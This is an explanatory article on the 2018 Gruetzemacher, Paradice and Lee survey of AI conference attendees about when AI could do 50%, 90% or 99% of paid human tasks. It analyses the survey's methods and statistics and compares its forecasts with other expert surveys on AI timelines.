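# Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's expert survey on transformative AI timelines

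## What did the survey ask, and whom did it ask?

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee of Auburn University asked people attending three AI conferences when AI would be able to do most paid human work. Such surveys are a common source of "AI timelines", or forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The best-known result is a median forecast of a 50% chance that AI systems will be able to do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and the same chance that they will be able to do 99% within 50 years.

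### Transformative AI and human tasks

Earlier surveys had mostly asked about human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do whatever a person can, or something close to it. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee thought this target left out too much, because a collection of AI systems might upend employment and much else without any one of them resembling a human mind. Gruetzemacher later made the case at greater length with Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019). They argued that terms such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) carry assumptions about what an advanced system must look like before it can change society, and imply that no other kind of system deserves concern.

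Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee also included nearer, more comprehensible targets because forecasting them takes less imagination. Large advances in AI could change the pace of later ones. An expert who builds narrow systems and is asked only about the most distant target may give a date without having imagined AI that speeds up AI research, a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or a sudden fall in the cost of computing.

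Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee adopted the term "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had used in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. They counted AI as transformative if it significantly transforms society by replacing humans in 50% or more of economically useful work.

The respondents did not see that term or that definition. They were asked about "human tasks", defined as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), an overview of several such surveys, reproduces the wording. To separate tasks from jobs, the questionnaire gave the example of an AI system that might not replace a lawyer entirely but might manage half of the tasks a lawyer typically performs.

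In this definition, "currently" limits the tasks to those that existed in 2018, so work invented later does not count. "Unique" suggests that each kind of task counts once, however many people do it. If so, half of all human tasks need not be half of the hours worked or wages paid. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's threshold for transformative AI refers instead to economically useful work, which is a different quantity. The definition does not list the tasks, so each respondent had to judge what 50% or 90% of them would amount to.

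The standard of performance was "at or above the level of a typical human". Taken literally, this is a low standard for skilled work, since a typical human cannot draft a contract or set a broken bone. Most respondents presumably had in mind a typical person who does the task for a living, but the wording does not specify this or set any condition on cost.

The question ended with the instruction "Think feasibility." Respondents were to say when AI could do the tasks, whether or not any employer was using it. This is a sensible question for AI researchers, who know more about what systems can do than about how firms adopt them. But it leaves a gap between the questions and the paper's definition, because a system that could replace people doesn't do so unless someone deploys it.

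### Narrow systems and a broadly capable system

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked about two ways in which AI might come to do 90% of human tasks. Many narrow systems, each built for one task or class of tasks, might together cover them. Alternatively, a single algorithm, which the researchers called a broadly capable system, might do them all.

The version with many systems draws partly on the work of Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler sets out a model called "comprehensive AI services", which treats AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks. He argues that general intelligence could take the form of a growing collection of such services, without needing a single central agent with a will of its own. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep expanding. Gruetzemacher,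 Paradice and Lee intended some of their scenarios to resemble Drexler's model and others to be closer to AGI. The resemblance is partial because their narrow scenarios cover the tasks that existing workers do and don't explicitly include systems that create other systems. However, AI research is itself paid work, so it is among the human tasks covered.

The survey asked about five scenarios. In three, narrow systems can collectively do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks. In the other two, a broadly capable system can do 90% or 99% of them. The survey did not include a scenario with a broadly capable system at 50%.

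Some of the scenarios imply others. AI that can do 99% of human tasks can also do 90% of them. The narrow questions were about what AI systems could do "collectively", so a single broadly capable system that could do 90% of tasks would also satisfy the narrow scenario at 90%. A consistent respondent therefore can't expect the broad version of a scenario before the narrow one, though the two may arrive together.

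### The questionnaire

The questionnaire opened with four calibration questions, each about the probability of a near-term event in AI, so that the researchers could later compare the answers with what happened to help judge how well each respondent forecasts. These were the only questions about narrow milestones, meaning particular achievements that can be checked individually. The rest were about human tasks in aggregate or computing power.

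Respondents next estimated the percentage of human tasks that AI could feasibly do at the time of the survey, five years later and ten years later. They didn't attach probabilities to these estimates, so an answer of 40% in five years, for example, is a best guess with no indication of how sure the person was.

The questions about the five scenarios reversed the procedure. The questionnaire fixed the percentage of tasks, and each respondent gave fifteen numbers: the years until each scenario would reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. Researchers call this the fixed-probability framing. The alternative, the fixed-years framing, asks how likely an event is by certain future years. The two framings should produce consistent answers, but Our World in Data notes that several studies have found that people give later dates under the fixed-years framing. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee used the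 fixed-probability framing for everyone, so their data cannot show how much the choice affected their respondents' answers.

The last two questions were about computing power. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had described an exponential rise in the computation used to train milestone AI systems, and the survey asked how long that trend would continue. It then asked how much faster the field would progress if every AI researcher had unlimited computing resources. Respondents answered on a graded scale. Neither question asks for a date for transformative AI, but both are relevant to the dates, since someone who thinks that progress depends on computing power, and that its growth will soon stall, has a reason to expect the scenarios later.

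### The respondents

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee recruited at two large general conferences held in Stockholm that summer, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and at the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI), held in Prague in August. HLAI drew people with a particular interest in the survey's subject. In the journal version of the paper, the researchers distinguish these "human-level AI practitioners" from "mainstream" ones.

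Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee wrote to 406 people, 286 from ICML and IJCAI in Stockholm and 120 from the HLAI conference in Prague. Half of them, 203, responded, and 164 finished the questionnaire, 119 from ICML and IJCAI and 45 from HLAI. HLAI attendees expected all five scenarios sooner than the others did, so any pooled result is affected by their share of the complete answers, which was a little over a quarter.

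The response rates in the paper do not match these counts. It reports 37.5% and 50.6% for the two groups, but 119 out of 286 is 41.6% and 45 out of 120 is 37.5%. The 37.5% matches the completion rate for the HLAI conference, which suggests a labelling error, but the 50.6% matches neither group. The paper's analysis of the calibration questions also gives the number of people who completed the survey as 157, while these counts add up to 164. These discrepancies don't change the forecasts much, but they make it harder to tell how much respondents differed from non-respondents, and the counts are safer to rely on than the percentages.

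Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee also coded each respondent's occupation (student, academic, researcher, engineer or executive), region of residence and gender for the statistical analysis. Only seven respondents were women, too few for any firm comparison with the men.

### Three levels that the survey did not use

The survey does not use the levels "narrowly transformative", "transformative" and "radically transformative" AI, which come from Gruetzemacher's later work with Whittlestone. The survey paper does at one point describe its five scenarios as levels of transformative AI, but only in the sense that some are more extreme than others.

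Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected that writers used "transformative" for anything from the AI already in use to a break in human history. Their core criterion was irreversible change in some important part of society. Such change can be more or less general (how many areas of life it reaches), fundamental (how far it alters the basic ways people live and work) and extreme (how large it is over a short time). Nuclear weapons suddenly and permanently changed conflict between great powers, but they affected fewer parts of life than electricity did.

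The 2019 version of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper mainly distinguished transformative from radically transformative AI, and subdivided the first category. The version published in the journal *Futures*, *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (2022), proposed three levels. Narrowly transformative AI brings irreversible change mainly within one domain, as swarms of drones might in warfare. Transformative AI changes most of the important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, large enough to show up as a break in measures of human well-being.

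These levels don't correspond well to 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks, because the levels describe what happens to society and the percentages describe what AI can do. Drone swarms could transform warfare while taking over a tiny fraction of the world's paid tasks. AI that could do half of all human tasks might also change little for years if law, cost or habit kept it out of use.

Even the two authors' own examples don't fit the survey's scale. Their examples of *radically* transformative AI include a broadly capable system and Drexler's comprehensive services, the model for some of the narrow scenarios. In explaining the term, they mention 50% of tasks alongside 90% and 99%. They also had doubts about the survey's 50% threshold, which they thought gave only a lower bound for significant change. They concede that nobody can say in advance which systems will fall at which level. This makes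 their levels awkward to forecast, a problem that a fixed share of tasks at least avoids.

### Three versions of the paper

The survey first appeared on the preprint server arXiv in January 2019, under the title *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*. A July 2019 revision added a review of earlier surveys and an analysis that used the calibration questions. Some of these questions could not be scored yet, so Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee instead examined whether people who had answered any of them with 0% or 100% also forecast the scenarios differently. Gruetzemacher's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), combined the survey with interviews, a statistical study of publications and the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing those of others.

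Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee published the journal article, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*, in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in December 2020. It uses the same survey as the preprints and reports the same headline medians, apart from rounding, but it refers to "labor-displacing AI" instead of transformative AI and calls the respondents practitioners instead of experts. The preprints addressed policy makers, while the article urges researchers who study the future of work to take seriously some extreme scenarios that still fall short of human-level AI.

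"Practitioners" is the more modest word and probably the better one, since attending a conference on AI does not make anyone an expert in forecasting it. The shift from feasible automation to labor displacement is harder to defend. In the article's highlights, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report a forecast of "90% labor displacement from AI", but the respondents had estimated when AI could feasibly do 90% of tasks, and had been told to consider only feasibility. Automating tasks need not displace workers, since the lawyer in their example could hand half of the work to a machine, take on twice as many clients and remain employed.

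## What did the respondents forecast?

In 2018, the median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks. The median forecasts were that it would be able to do 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028.

Individual estimates ranged from almost none of the tasks to almost all of them. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee concluded that these answers had little value as quantitative forecasts. Some of the spread probably reflects different ideas of what counts as a task. The researchers saw a sign of agreement in how the answers were distributed. For 2018 and 2023, most people gave low figures and a minority gave much higher ones, while for 2028 the pattern was reversed. But this is weak evidence, because percentages stop at 0 and 100, so answers centred on 21.5% have more room to spread upwards and those centred on 60% have more room downwards.

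### Dates for the scenarios

The main median answers for the scenarios were as follows, in years until the given chance and as calendar dates counted from 2018.

| Scenario | Chance | Median answer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, 90% of tasks | 10% | 10 years | 2028 |
| Narrow systems, 90% of tasks | 50% | 25 years | 2043 |
| Broadly capable system, 90% of tasks | 10% | 15 years | 2033 |
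| Narrow systems, 99% of tasks | 10% | 25 years | 2043 |
| Broadly capable system, 99% of tasks | 10% | 30 years | 2048 |
| Broadly capable system, 99% of tasks | 50% | 50 years | 2068 |

Respondents expected narrow systems at 50% of tasks soonest, and their ranges for that scenario were the narrowest.

The medians imply that progress will slow as fewer tasks remain. Going from 21.5% to 60% in ten years means adding almost four percentage points a year. At that pace AI would reach 90% in about 2036, but the median date for an even chance of 90% was 2043. The next nine points take another 25 years, as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%. Respondents seem to have thought that the last tasks would be much harder than the rest.

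The published 15-year median for a 10% chance of automating 99% of tasks is in doubt. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give that figure in the abstract of the 2020 journal article, along with 10 years for 90% of tasks. The preprint has 25 years for 99% with narrow systems and 30 years with a broadly capable system. Its only 15-year median for a 10% chance is for a broadly capable system automating 90% of tasks. The abstract contains no explanation for the change. The difference matters because the article's case for taking extreme scenarios seriously rests partly on these early dates, and a 10% chance of near-total automation by 2033 is much more urgent than the same chance by 2043 or 2048.

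### From individual answers to a group forecast

Three answers from one person give three points on a curve that shows how likely the event is by each future year. To fill in the rest, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's points. This is a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two numbers fix each curve: the shape $k$ determines its form, and the scale $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis. The probability that the event has happened by year $t$ is

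$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx,$$

where $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. The researchers chose the curve by least squares, meaning that they looked for the values of $k$ and $\theta$ that made the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the answers as small as possible.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines this problem in a later survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, which had used the same family of curves. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. Least squares allows this because it gives a gap of ten percentage points the same weight everywhere, although moving from 90%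 to near-certainty is a much bigger change of mind than moving from 50% to 60%. Most fits were acceptable, however, and more flexible curves barely changed the group forecast.

The researchers combined the respondents' curves by taking the median of their probabilities for each future year. These medians form the median aggregate forecast. The method comes from *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013).

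Three invented respondents show how it works. Ada's answers for 10%, 50% and 90% are 5, 15 and 35 years, Ben's are 20, 60 and 140, and Cleo's are 50, 150 and 350. Gamma curves with a shape of 2 and scales of about 9, 36 and 89 years come within one percentage point of all nine answers. They give these probabilities:

| Years from now | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 85% | 21% | 5% | 21% | 37% |
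| 60 | 99% | 50% | 15% | 50% | 55% |
| 140 | 100% | 90% | 46% | 90% | 79% |

At 30 years, Ada's high probability raises the mean well above the median. By 140 years, her probability can barely rise further, and Cleo's low probability keeps the mean below the median. The mean curve therefore reaches 10%, 50% and 90% after about 9, 51 and 224 years, compared with about 20, 60 and 140 for the median curve. The median curve here is Ben's because the three curves never cross. With the 150 or so real respondents, many curves cross, so the median comes from different people at different points in time.

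Adamczewski found the same pattern in the AI Impacts data, where the median probabilities were lower than the mean ones for earlier years and higher for later years. A median forecast therefore looks more certain than a mean forecast made from the same answers.

Using the median has some theoretical support. Hora and colleagues showed that it is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated, which means that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. These respondents may not meet either condition, because AI researchers read the same papers and go to the same conferences, and nobody had established that the respondents were well calibrated. Adamczewski also preferred the median, but mostly for convenience, and had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

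Averaging the years themselves works much worse. The median answer for a 50% chance of a broadly capable system at 99% of tasks was 50 years, while the mean was 106. Answers can't be below zero but have no upper limit. Among 149 people, one answer of 3,000 years adds about 20 years to the mean and hardly moves the median. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean number of years to a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence was about 457,000, while the median was 50.

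The survey has two sets of central figures, and later writers do not always use the same one. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, since updated) gives 2046, 2074 and 2117 as this survey's 10%, 50% and 90% dates. These are 28, 56 and 99 years after 2018, and they match the median aggregate forecast for the broadly capable system at 99%. For the same scenario, the medians of the raw answers are 2048 for the 10% date and 2068 for the 50% date.

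The likely causes of the six-year gap between 2068 and 2074 are the imperfect fit of the curves and perhaps differences in whose answers each calculation included. Taking medians of probabilities instead of years does not explain the gap, because both methods would give the same dates if every curve passed exactly through the respondent's answers. The gap is small compared with the disagreement among respondents, but it is a reason not to treat either date as precise.

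### Respondents who answered "never"

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee counted any answer of more than 5,000 years as "never". Fifteen respondents gave such an answer for each of the two 99% scenarios, and five to eight did so for each of the other three. The researchers left these answers out of the numerical analysis.

Leaving out the "never" answers makes the forecasts somewhat earlier than they would otherwise be. "Never" has no numerical value, but it is later than any date, so it can still count towards a median. For the 99% scenario, 15 of the 164 people who finished the questionnaire answered "never". If all 164 answers are ordered from earliest to latest, with "never" last, the median falls between the 82nd and 83rd. That is at about the 55th percentile of the 149 numerical answers, instead of the 50th. The median might not move at all, since people tend to answer in round numbers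 and many may have chosen the same one. For the other three scenarios, the shift is only to about the 52nd or 53rd percentile.

The omission matters more for whether these scenarios will happen at all. About 9% of respondents said the 99% scenarios would not happen within any period worth discussing, and the group forecast excludes their view. The gamma curves also can't represent milder doubt, such as a one-in-five chance that AI will never do 99% of human tasks, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%.

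### How the HLAI attendees differed

The medians also combine two rather different groups. Attendees of the HLAI conference gave a median of 15 years for an even chance that AI could do 90% of human tasks, ten years sooner than the full sample. The groups largely agreed about the next decade but differed on the more extreme scenarios.

HLAI attendees might have differed from the other respondents in occupation or region as well as in their interest in human-level AI. To separate these influences, the researchers used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic while holding others fixed. The characteristics were occupation, region, conference and gender. For each scenario, the outcomes were the logarithm of the 50% answer, which reflects how soon a person expects the scenario, and the logarithm of the gap between the 90% and 10% answers, which reflects how wide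 a range the person gives.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee estimated the equations together, using a method called seemingly unrelated regressions. The same people answered every question, so a respondent whose date is unexpectedly late may also give an unexpectedly wide range, and the method allows for this. It makes little practical difference here, because when every equation contains the same characteristics, it produces the same coefficients as separate ordinary regressions.

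Because the outcomes are logarithms, each coefficient converts into a ratio. The coefficient for the HLAI conference was −0.774 in the broadly capable system scenario at 99%. Assuming natural logarithms, the default in the researchers' statistical software, the ratio is $e^{-0.774}$, or about 0.46. A comparable HLAI attendee would therefore forecast about 23 years if an ICML or IJCAI attendee forecast 50.

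| Scenario | HLAI date, as a ratio to the others' | p-value | HLAI range, as a ratio to the others' | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, 50% | 0.69 | 0.061 | 0.59 | 0.043 |
| Narrow systems, 90% | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.43 | 0.001 |
| Broadly capable system, 90% | 0.50 | below 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.004 |
| Narrow systems, 99% | 0.54 | 0.002 | 0.54 | 0.019 |
| Broadly capable system, 99% | 0.46 | below 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.005 |

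The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups had the same views. The difference in dates is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 for the four more extreme scenarios, but not for narrow systems at 50%. The preprint describes all five differences as significant, which is true only with a looser threshold of 0.1.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee also concluded that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, but they measured uncertainty in years. Someone who halves all three answers also halves the gap between the first and the last, even though the gap stays the same relative to the answers. For both 99% scenarios, the HLAI attendees' ranges were shorter by almost exactly the same factor as their dates. Their ranges were noticeably tighter than their earlier dates would imply only for the two narrow scenarios at 50% and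 90%.

Nothing else in the regressions stands out. Respondents in Europe and North America gave earlier dates for narrow systems at 99%, and those in Asia gave wider ranges for both 90% scenarios, but four of the 90 coefficients outside the HLAI results have p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. The researchers mention a weak effect of gender for narrow systems at 90%, but their table lists it under the broadly capable system. The sample included so few women that the effect means little in either case.

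Respondents' conference, job, region and gender together explained little of the disagreement in their forecasts. R-squared, the share of the variation that a regression accounts for, was between 6% and 16% for the dates and between 6% and 13% for the ranges.

### Naïve calibration

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee could not yet score all the calibration questions, so they tried a shortcut they called "naïve calibration". They assumed that nobody without inside information should be completely certain about the future, and so treated an answer of 0% or 100% as a sign of poor forecasting. Of 157 respondents, 41 had given at least one such answer. The researchers then repeated the regressions, adding whether a respondent had done this as an extra characteristic.

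It had no clear relation to the dates in any scenario, but it was related to the width of the ranges for the two 99% scenarios (p = 0.031 for narrow systems and p = 0.011 for the broadly capable system). The difference between HLAI attendees and the others shrank slightly but remained clear for the four more extreme scenarios.

The researchers called the results inconclusive and recommended a more carefully designed experiment. They saw some promise in the broadly capable system at 99%, where R-squared rose by about two percentage points for the dates and six for the ranges. But in their table, the original R-squared values for the two 99% scenarios are identical to four decimal places, although the coefficients differ, so one pair is probably a copying error. If the wrong pair is the one for the broadly capable system, the reported improvement may not be real. In most of the other cases,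 R-squared fell when they added the new characteristic. Ordinary R-squared can't fall that way on the same data, so the figures may be adjusted for the number of characteristics, or the sample may have changed.

The premise is also questionable, because some people who type 0% mean "less than half a percent", which can be a sensible forecast of a very unlikely event. A rule that treats them like someone who is certain how a coin will land will misclassify some good forecasters.

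### Computing power

Respondents considered the trend in computing power that OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* described, in which the computation behind milestone AI systems grew roughly tenfold each year, doubling about every three and a half months. Custom hardware accounted for part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

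The median aggregate forecast was a better than 75% chance that this trend would last another ten years. Ten more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply the computation by ten billion. The respondents may have worked this out and accepted it, but many of them may have endorsed continued rapid growth in general without calculating what this rate would produce.

Just over half of respondents (51.2%) expected the rate of progress to at least double if every researcher had unlimited computing resources. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee saw a general consensus that more computing would help, but almost half of the respondents thought that even unlimited computing would not double the rate of progress. Those respondents presumably believed that something else, such as new ideas, data or skilled people, was holding the field back.

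In the journal article's highlights, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the computing forecasts make extreme labor-displacing AI plausible within the decade. Neither computing question mentioned human tasks, so this inference also depends on how many more tasks AI can do for a given increase in computing power, which respondents were not asked about.

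## How do the forecasts compare with other expert surveys?

Surveys of this kind go back to 1972, when the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show adult human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016) give the answers as percentages in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, but the figures add up to 62 and look more like numbers of people. If so, 44 of the 62 chose 50 years or longer. As AI Impacts points out, this does not fit the common belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic.

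Later polls were often small or drew heavily on enthusiasts. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference for *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses in 2012 and 2013, 72 of them from people at AGI conferences. The median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do most human professions was 2040 in the AGI group, compared with 2050 among respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

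Most of the larger surveys since 2016 have gone to people who published at leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first, from 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) described a similar survey from 2019, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covered surveys from 2022 and 2023 that repeated the 2016 questions. In 2017, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, surveyed specialists in AI and robotics.

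The dates below are for a 50% chance, except Michie's, which is the median answer to a question that didn't ask for probabilities. Where a survey used both framings, the date combines them.

| Survey | Respondents | Target | Framing | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Intelligence at adult human level | Choice of time spans | 2022 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 | Passing the Turing test | Probably fixed-probability | 2040 |
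| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | Fixed-probability | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Both | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 in AI, 101 in robotics | Almost the same as in 2016 | Probably fixed-probability | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2018 | 164 | 90% or 99% of human tasks, at or above the level of a typical human (narrow systems) | Fixed-probability | 2043 (90%), 2068 (99%) |
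| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | Both | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | Same as in 2016 | Both | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Same as in 2016 | Both | 2047 |

The surveys' targets differ so much that their dates cannot simply be read as a trend. Müller and Bostrom's target is especially hard to compare, because "most human professions" could mean just over half of them or nearly all, and they later thought it might have been better to specify which. Their date of 2040 could equally be compared with 2028 (ten years after the survey) or 2043, the 2018 survey's medians for narrow systems at 50% and 90% of tasks.

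### Two headline dates from one survey

Two well-known overviews use different results from the 2018 survey. AI Impacts lists 2074, which matches the median aggregate forecast for a broadly capable system that can do 99% of human tasks. Our World in Data charts the answers about AI systems that can collectively do 99% of tasks. The median of those answers is 50 years, or 2068.

The median of the raw answers is 50 years for both 99% scenarios, so the choice of scenario alone does not explain the gap. The choice of statistic alone does not explain it either, since the median aggregate forecast for narrow systems is 50.42 years, which also gives 2068.

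Both choices are reasonable. AI Impacts was collecting forecasts of human-level AI, and a single algorithm that can do 99% of tasks is closer to that idea than a collection of narrow systems is. Our World in Data wanted the question most comparable with those in the two other surveys on its chart. Those questions were about what machines could do, and they didn't require one system to do everything.

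But the choice of forecast largely determines whether the 2018 respondents look cautious or bold. According to AI Impacts, the median dates for a 50% chance range from 2035 to 2074 across twelve surveys, and the 2018 survey's is the latest. If the comparison used its forecast for narrow systems able to do 90% of tasks, the date would be 2043, earlier than that of any other expert group on the list surveyed since 2016.

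The 2018 median of 2068 coincidentally matches the 50% date that Our World in Data's notes list for people who received the fixed-years framing in the 2016 survey.

### The closest matches

Zhang and colleagues' survey is the best comparison for the 90% scenario for narrow systems, because its respondents were asked when machines would "collectively" be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Under the fixed-probability framing, they gave an even chance by about 2050, about seven years later than the 2043 forecast in the 2018 survey. Our World in Data's chart instead compares their answers with the 99% scenario, which makes the 2018 forecast look about 18 years later than that of Zhang and colleagues' fixed-probability group.

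Both surveys also drew on the 2018 ICML conference. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee recruited many of their respondents there, and Zhang and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at it. ICML authors accounted for 198 of the 296 people in Zhang and colleagues' analysis.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the standard of performance, since it is harder for a machine to be better than the median person paid to do a task than to perform "at or above the level of a typical human". The 2018 sample also included the HLAI conference attendees, whose median for this scenario was only 15 years. Without them, the 2018 forecast would probably be closer to 2050.

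Zhang and colleagues also defined the tasks more precisely. They defined economically relevant tasks as those in O\*NET, a US database of what people do in existing occupations, and told respondents to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, such as jury service.

The comparison at 99% is more puzzling. The 2018 median was 2068, while Our World in Data read a date of 2054 off a chart for the fixed-probability group in the 2016 survey. The 2018 date should be the earlier one because its target was easier. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can also do 99% of tasks as well as a typical human.

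The date of 2054 comes from a mean of fitted curves, but this does not explain the difference. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also gives the plain medians for the fixed-probability group, which can be compared with the plain medians for narrow systems at 99% in 2018.

| Chance | Every task, 2016 survey | 99% of tasks, 2018 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 years | 25 years |
| 50% | 40 years | 50 years |
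| 90% | 100 years | 99 years |

The 2018 respondents gave later dates for the 10% and 50% chances, but almost the same date for the 90% chance. The HLAI conference attendees can't explain the later dates, because their answers made the 2018 dates earlier.

The order of the questions might explain why the easier target, 99% of tasks, received a later date than "every task" did in the 2016 survey. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked about 50% of tasks first, then 90%, then 99%. Someone who has just put 90% of tasks 25 years away is likely to think about the difficult tasks that remain and choose a much later date for 99%. The 2016 respondents did not have these intermediate steps, and some may have taken "every task" as a loose description of human-level AI. Neither survey tested this explanation.

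Differences in aggregation matter less for the 50% date than for the others. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues drew a single gamma curve using the median of the respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters. When they applied this method to the 2016 data, the 50% date moved only from 2061 to 2058, but the 10% date moved from 2025 to 2032. The 10% dates from two surveys can therefore differ by several years even if the respondents had the same views.

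The 90% dates are even less comparable. AI Impacts gives 2186 for the 2023 survey, based on the mean of the curves, and 2117 for the 2018 survey, based on the median. The gap is therefore not evidence that researchers had become more doubtful about AI in the long run.

### How the wording changes the dates

Researchers give noticeably different forecasts depending on how a question is framed. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of the respondents to the fixed-probability framing and half to the fixed-years framing. The first group forecast an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second group within 34 years.

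In 2016, respondents asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median of 40 years. Others, asked for the chance that it would exist in 40 years, gave a median of 30%. If the framing made no difference, the second median should have been about 50%.

Three surveys allow both framings to be compared with the combined forecast. The figures are the number of years from each survey to a 50% chance. The 2016 figures for the separate framings were read from a chart.

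| Survey year | Fixed-probability | Fixed-years | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38 | 52 | 45 |
| 2019 | 31 | 51 | 41 |
| 2023 | 17 | 34 | 24 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the fixed-probability framing made timelines 57% shorter in 2019. They seem to have misread their regression, in which the outcome is a logarithm and the coefficient is −0.570. Since $e^{-0.570}$ is about 0.57, the timelines were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. This is also closer to the figures of 31 and 51 years, since 31 is 39% less than 51.

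Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee used only the fixed-probability framing for their scenarios, so their dates are probably earlier than a mix of both framings would have given. In the three surveys above, the combined forecast was 1.2 to 1.4 times as far away as the fixed-probability one. Applying those ratios to the 2018 medians would move the 90% date from 2043 to about 2048–2053, and the 99% date from 2068 to about 2077–2089. These adjustments are rough because the effect varies between surveys and the targets were different.

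Grace and colleagues found no clear evidence that either framing produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. The adjustment is useful for comparing the 2018 dates with combined forecasts from other surveys, but it doesn't make the dates more accurate or show that 2043 is too early.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. The 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. The gap was similar in 2016, when the forecasts were 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations.

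These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The 2016 respondents also gave a median of 50 years for automating the work of an AI researcher, ten years longer than the median for automating all tasks, even though AI research is one of those tasks.

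Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They had probably already pictured several things that would be hard to automate.

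The 2018 survey asked about tasks and explicitly distinguished them from jobs, which probably also made its dates earlier. This is another reason to be wary of the phrase "labor displacement" in the 2020 journal article, since readers may think it means the loss of whole jobs.

### Changes since 2018

Expectations changed little in the years around the 2018 survey. Using the same aggregation method for both years, Zhang and colleagues found a 50% date of 2058 in the 2016 data and 2060 in their own 2019 data. They also resurveyed some 2016 participants. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

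AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) again gave almost the same result, with a 50% date of 2059, which Grace and colleagues later gave as 2060. In the October 2023 survey, the date was 2047, and the forecast for full automation of labor had moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The 2023 survey's wider range of conferences is unlikely to explain the change, because respondents from the added conferences had similar views to the rest.

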